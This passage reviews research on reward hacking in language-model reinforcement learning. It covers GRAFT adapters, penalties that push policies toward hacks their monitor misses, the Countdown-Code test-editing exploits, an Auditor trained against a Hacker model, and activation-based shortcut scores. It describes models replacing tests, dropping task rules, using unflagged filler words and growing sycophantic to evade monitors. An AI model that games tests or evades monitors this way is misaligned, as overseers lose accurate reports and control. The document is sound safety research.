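Under GRAFT, the policy gains nothing by switching from flagged hacks to unflagged ones. The monitor's verdict still decides which parameters change, and the retain adapter still learns from unflagged hacks, as a policy does when the program drops flagged rollouts. But with GRAFT, flagged hacks stay common in the rollouts, so the policy is under less pressure to find other kinds.

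GRAFT is based on gradient routing, an older general technique. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) studied gradient routing as a way to remove dangerous capabilities from language models when some of the harmful training data is mislabeled. Random labeling errors are easier to handle than the errors in Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, where the monitors miss entire kinds of hack.

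### Why a penalty favors the hack that the monitor misses

One of their small test environments asks simple questions about household objects. A correct answer earns 1. On questions about color, the reward also mistakenly adds 0.1 for each of four filler words, up to a total of 0.3. The monitor flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but not "indeed". The table gives the rewards for four answers to a question about the color of a banana, with and without this environment's penalty of 10.

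| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| Correct, with "actually" | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| Correct, with "indeed" | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| Wrong, with "actually" | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 |

Without a penalty, the policy often used both "indeed" and "actually". With the penalty, it consistently used "indeed", which then received the highest reward. That was only 0.1 more than a plain correct answer received, but GRPO's normalization magnifies small reward differences within a group.

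The policy already used this evasion before training. It hacked in 8.0% of its answers, and in 6.4% of all answers the hack was of the kind the monitor misses, so the monitor's recall was only about 20% from the start. The example shows training selecting an existing hack, not an accurate monitor becoming less accurate.

### Results in Countdown-Code

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task by Khalifa and colleagues in which the model can edit both the problem and its test. The model could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the rule about using each number once, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor flagged only the replaced tests. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of rollouts, and 2.0% were hacks the monitor could detect.

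A penalty eliminated the detectable hack, but the policy then removed the number rule in about 26% of rollouts. Changing the penalty's size made little difference. Ward and colleagues also simulated a developer who picks the best run using only the proxy reward and the monitor's flags. With GRAFT excluded, this developer would have picked a penalized run that hacked in 28% of rollouts.

With GRAFT, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts while both adapters were on. After the researchers removed the forget adapter, hacks of all kinds fell to 1.6%. On a version of the task where hacking is impossible, the final model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points above the starting model's, according to the main text. An appendix table implies a gain of 19 points (from 60.2% to 79.2%).

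A control run shows that these results depend on the monitor. It used the same adapters and anchor environment, and it too ended by removing the forget adapter, but every rollout from the main task updated both adapters. The resulting model solved about as many problems as GRAFT's but hacked in about 22% of rollouts. The anchor environment mattered much less here, as GRAFT without it had a final hacking rate of 0.4% and a solve rate of 77.8%.

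Khalifa and colleagues had more success with penalties in the same testbed because their detector caught every hack. Each hack requires changing a file, so comparing the files before and after reveals it. In their runs with a Qwen2.5 model, penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 kept hacking below 20% while the true reward kept improving. A penalty can therefore work here even when a hack still earns more than a failed attempt, if the check covers every kind of hack.

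The hacking stored in the forget adapter also carried over to one other coding task. On LeetCode problems with a similar loophole, the model hacked in 39.6% of rollouts with both adapters and 9.9% with the forget adapter removed. The starting model hacked in 11.5%. Most of these hacks hard-coded the expected answers, which is impossible in Countdown-Code. The policy trained with a penalty hard-coded answers in 28.8% of rollouts on these problems, up from 8.8% for the starting model.

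GRAFT's advantage over other methods depends on the task. One other method, *inoculation prompting*, involves instructing the policy to hack during training and leaving out that instruction afterwards. It did worse than GRAFT in the main experiment, but the two performed equally well when only half of the prompts allowed hacks.

### Six small tasks and a larger model

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six simple environments, including the one about household objects. Penalizing or dropping flagged rollouts produced policies whose hacks almost all went undetected. Models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with any other method and did better than the starting model on the intended tasks. The researchers also lowered the monitor's recall on detectable hacks from 100% to as little as 10%. At every level, GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty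 did, though often with worse task performance.

In these runs, the monitor was less separate from the reward than in the main experiment. The anchor rollouts, a fifth of the total, came from the same task rather than a separate environment. They ran with only the retain adapter on, and any that the monitor flagged had 2 subtracted from their reward. Without any anchor rollouts, task performance fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third.

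The researchers had also tuned the environments so that ordinary training produced mostly detectable hacks and a penalty failed to stop the others. When they swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an addition task, GRAFT's final model hacked about 60% of the time. In two other environments, hacking stayed close to zero after the same swap. GRAFT seems to need a monitor that detects a substantial share of the hacks made common by training.

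Both sets of reinforcement learning runs were long enough for penalized policies to switch to undetected hacks. The small models trained for 500 to 2,000 steps, until their behavior settled, and the Countdown-Code runs lasted 200 steps. In some of the small environments, the final model's hacking fell only after the reward had leveled off, so stopping early would have made GRAFT look worse.

In the largest experiment, Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of coding transcripts written by stronger models, so the experiment does not test adaptation. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and the researchers labeled a random 20% of those. They tested the trained model on 99 new tasks with a prompt telling it to exploit the grading. It never hacked, whereas the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30% of tasks. A model trained without routing hacked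 on about 80%.

Even with zero hacks in 99 attempts, the true hack rate could be as high as about 3%, and each method had only one training run. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT.

### Why unflagged hacks may stay out of the final model

The retain adapter receives updates from unflagged hacks, so GRAFT needs some other reason for the final model not to learn them. Ward and colleagues suggest three:

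- Flagged hacks already earn the full reward, so the policy has little reason to explore other kinds. In Countdown-Code, undetected hacks never became common.
- The forget adapter may make an unflagged hack likely before the update, which leaves less for the retain adapter to learn. In a simple choice between two outputs, the update that makes one of them more likely is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. It is nine times as large at a probability of 10% as at 90%.
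- The forget adapter may already contain features useful for hacking. An update from an unflagged hack would then mostly strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

Reduced exploration cannot explain the results with fixed transcripts or the results in the small environments where the policy kept producing undetected hacks. The evidence for the other two explanations is weak, and both work only if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks extends to unflagged ones.

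Allowing flagged hacks can also make a policy hack so often that it produces few honest solutions to learn from. In the earlier three-action example with β = 0.1, removing the penalty cuts undetectable hacks from 42.5% of rollouts to 1%, but honest rollouts also fall to about 1%. In one version of a sorting task, the model hacked on every kind of prompt, and GRAFT could not teach it to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worth learning on some prompts.

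Removing the forget adapter can also delete useful skills, since unflagged honest solutions update both adapters. This may help explain why GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a post about the method, notes that the experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning runs used no LLM judge and involved only single responses, not long, multi-step tasks.

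### An auditor trained against a hacker

Another approach leaves the check's verdict in the reward but first trains the check against a model that tries to evade it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this in two stages. In the first, a language model called the Hacker looks for responses that a fixed reward model scores too highly. A classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

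R + 0.5 × log A

where R is the reward model's score, and a KL penalty keeps the Hacker near its starting point. If A is 0.9, the second term costs the Hacker about 0.05. If A is 0.01, it costs about 2.3. The Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's recent outputs and from older ones that had fooled it.

In the second stage, the Auditor stays frozen while a new policy trains on

R × A^γ

with γ set to 2 or 3. For γ = 3, a response with an A of 0.9 keeps 73% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.2 keeps less than 1%. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

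| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on R alone | Trained with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average response length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Coding hacks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The Auditor nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy and length, but coding hacks remained almost five times as common as before training. Success on held-out coding tests was 38.4%, slightly better than the 37.1% without the Auditor.

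Training against an evasive Hacker seems to make the Auditor more useful. When Beigi and colleagues reduced the weight on evasion from 0.5 to 0.1, the final policy's hacking rate on coding tasks rose from 18.4% to 29.6%. Raising the weight to 1 lowered the rate only to 17.5% and hurt coding performance.

The Auditor kept changing while the Hacker adapted to it, but it was frozen when the final policy was trained. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to hold up because it learned from a Hacker trained explicitly to evade it, and they consider the pressure from ordinary training milder. But multiplying the reward by A also gives the final policy an incentive to evade the Auditor. The KL penalty in the second stage was half as strong as the Hacker's (0.05 instead of 0.1), so the policy could move into behavior the Hacker never reached.

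We can't tell from the reported error rates whether the Auditor kept working. For coding, its false positive rate was 5.6%, it missed 5.2% of exploits, and its AUROC was 0.84. The AUROC and the error rates must come from different test sets, because a classifier with those error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.89. The paper does not report the Auditor's recall on the final policy's outputs, so the remaining 18.4% could be mostly hacks it misses.

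An Auditor also detects mainly the kinds of hacks its Hacker tried. One trained on sycophancy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on coding hacks. The Hackers' behavior carried over more readily. Training a Hacker only on coding hacks raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 36.2% to 58.7%.

### A shortcut score in the advantage

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, apply a score from the policy's own activations before GRPO calculates advantages. They wrote pairs of sentences on non-coding topics, with one sentence in each pair describing a shortcut. The average difference in activations over 60 pairs gives a *shortcut direction*, and a rollout's score measures how far its activations point in that direction.

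Let z be a rollout's score relative to its group, in standard deviations. The more successful version of the method leaves the reward unchanged if z is zero or less. Otherwise,

new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z. GRPO then normalizes the new rewards as usual.

The experiments used the same coding loophole as *Steering RL Training*, so a successful hack earned 3.5 and a failed attempt that compiled earned 0.5. For a hack with a z of 1, σ(z) is 0.73. With an α of 1, the hack still earns 0.94, more than the failed attempt, but with an α of 2 it earns −1.6. Raising α from 1 to 2 accordingly cut the hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini, a four-billion-parameter model, and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Without the method, Phi-4-mini's rate was 99.9%.

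Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems after training with this method, compared with 1.2% without it and 15.2% after training without the loophole. The program counts hacks without using the shortcut score, so the reduction in hacks is real.

The paper appears to describe the score incorrectly. In its description, the activations come from the last token of the prompt, but all rollouts in a group share the same prompt, so their scores would be identical and the method would do nothing. The experiments presumably used activations from the responses.

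As with the penalty on early commitment, the method compares scores only within a group, so if every rollout is a hack, training still favors the hacks with lower scores.

Wu and Tang did not test whether the score still identified hacks in policies trained to lower it. They found that the shortcut direction barely changed during ordinary training and during training that led to hacking, but neither run included the penalty. Even if the direction stayed fixed under the penalty, the score could miss hacks, because a policy could learn to hack while its activations point less strongly along that direction.

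A newer method leaves a similar gap between detection and training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model, without using the model's own hacks as examples. The unchanged monitor detected hacking even after reinforcement learning made hacking more common. In a separate test, Qu used the monitor's internal representation to guide training, which reduced hacking and increased successful honest answers. The detection result therefore does not cover a policy trained under the monitor's guidance.
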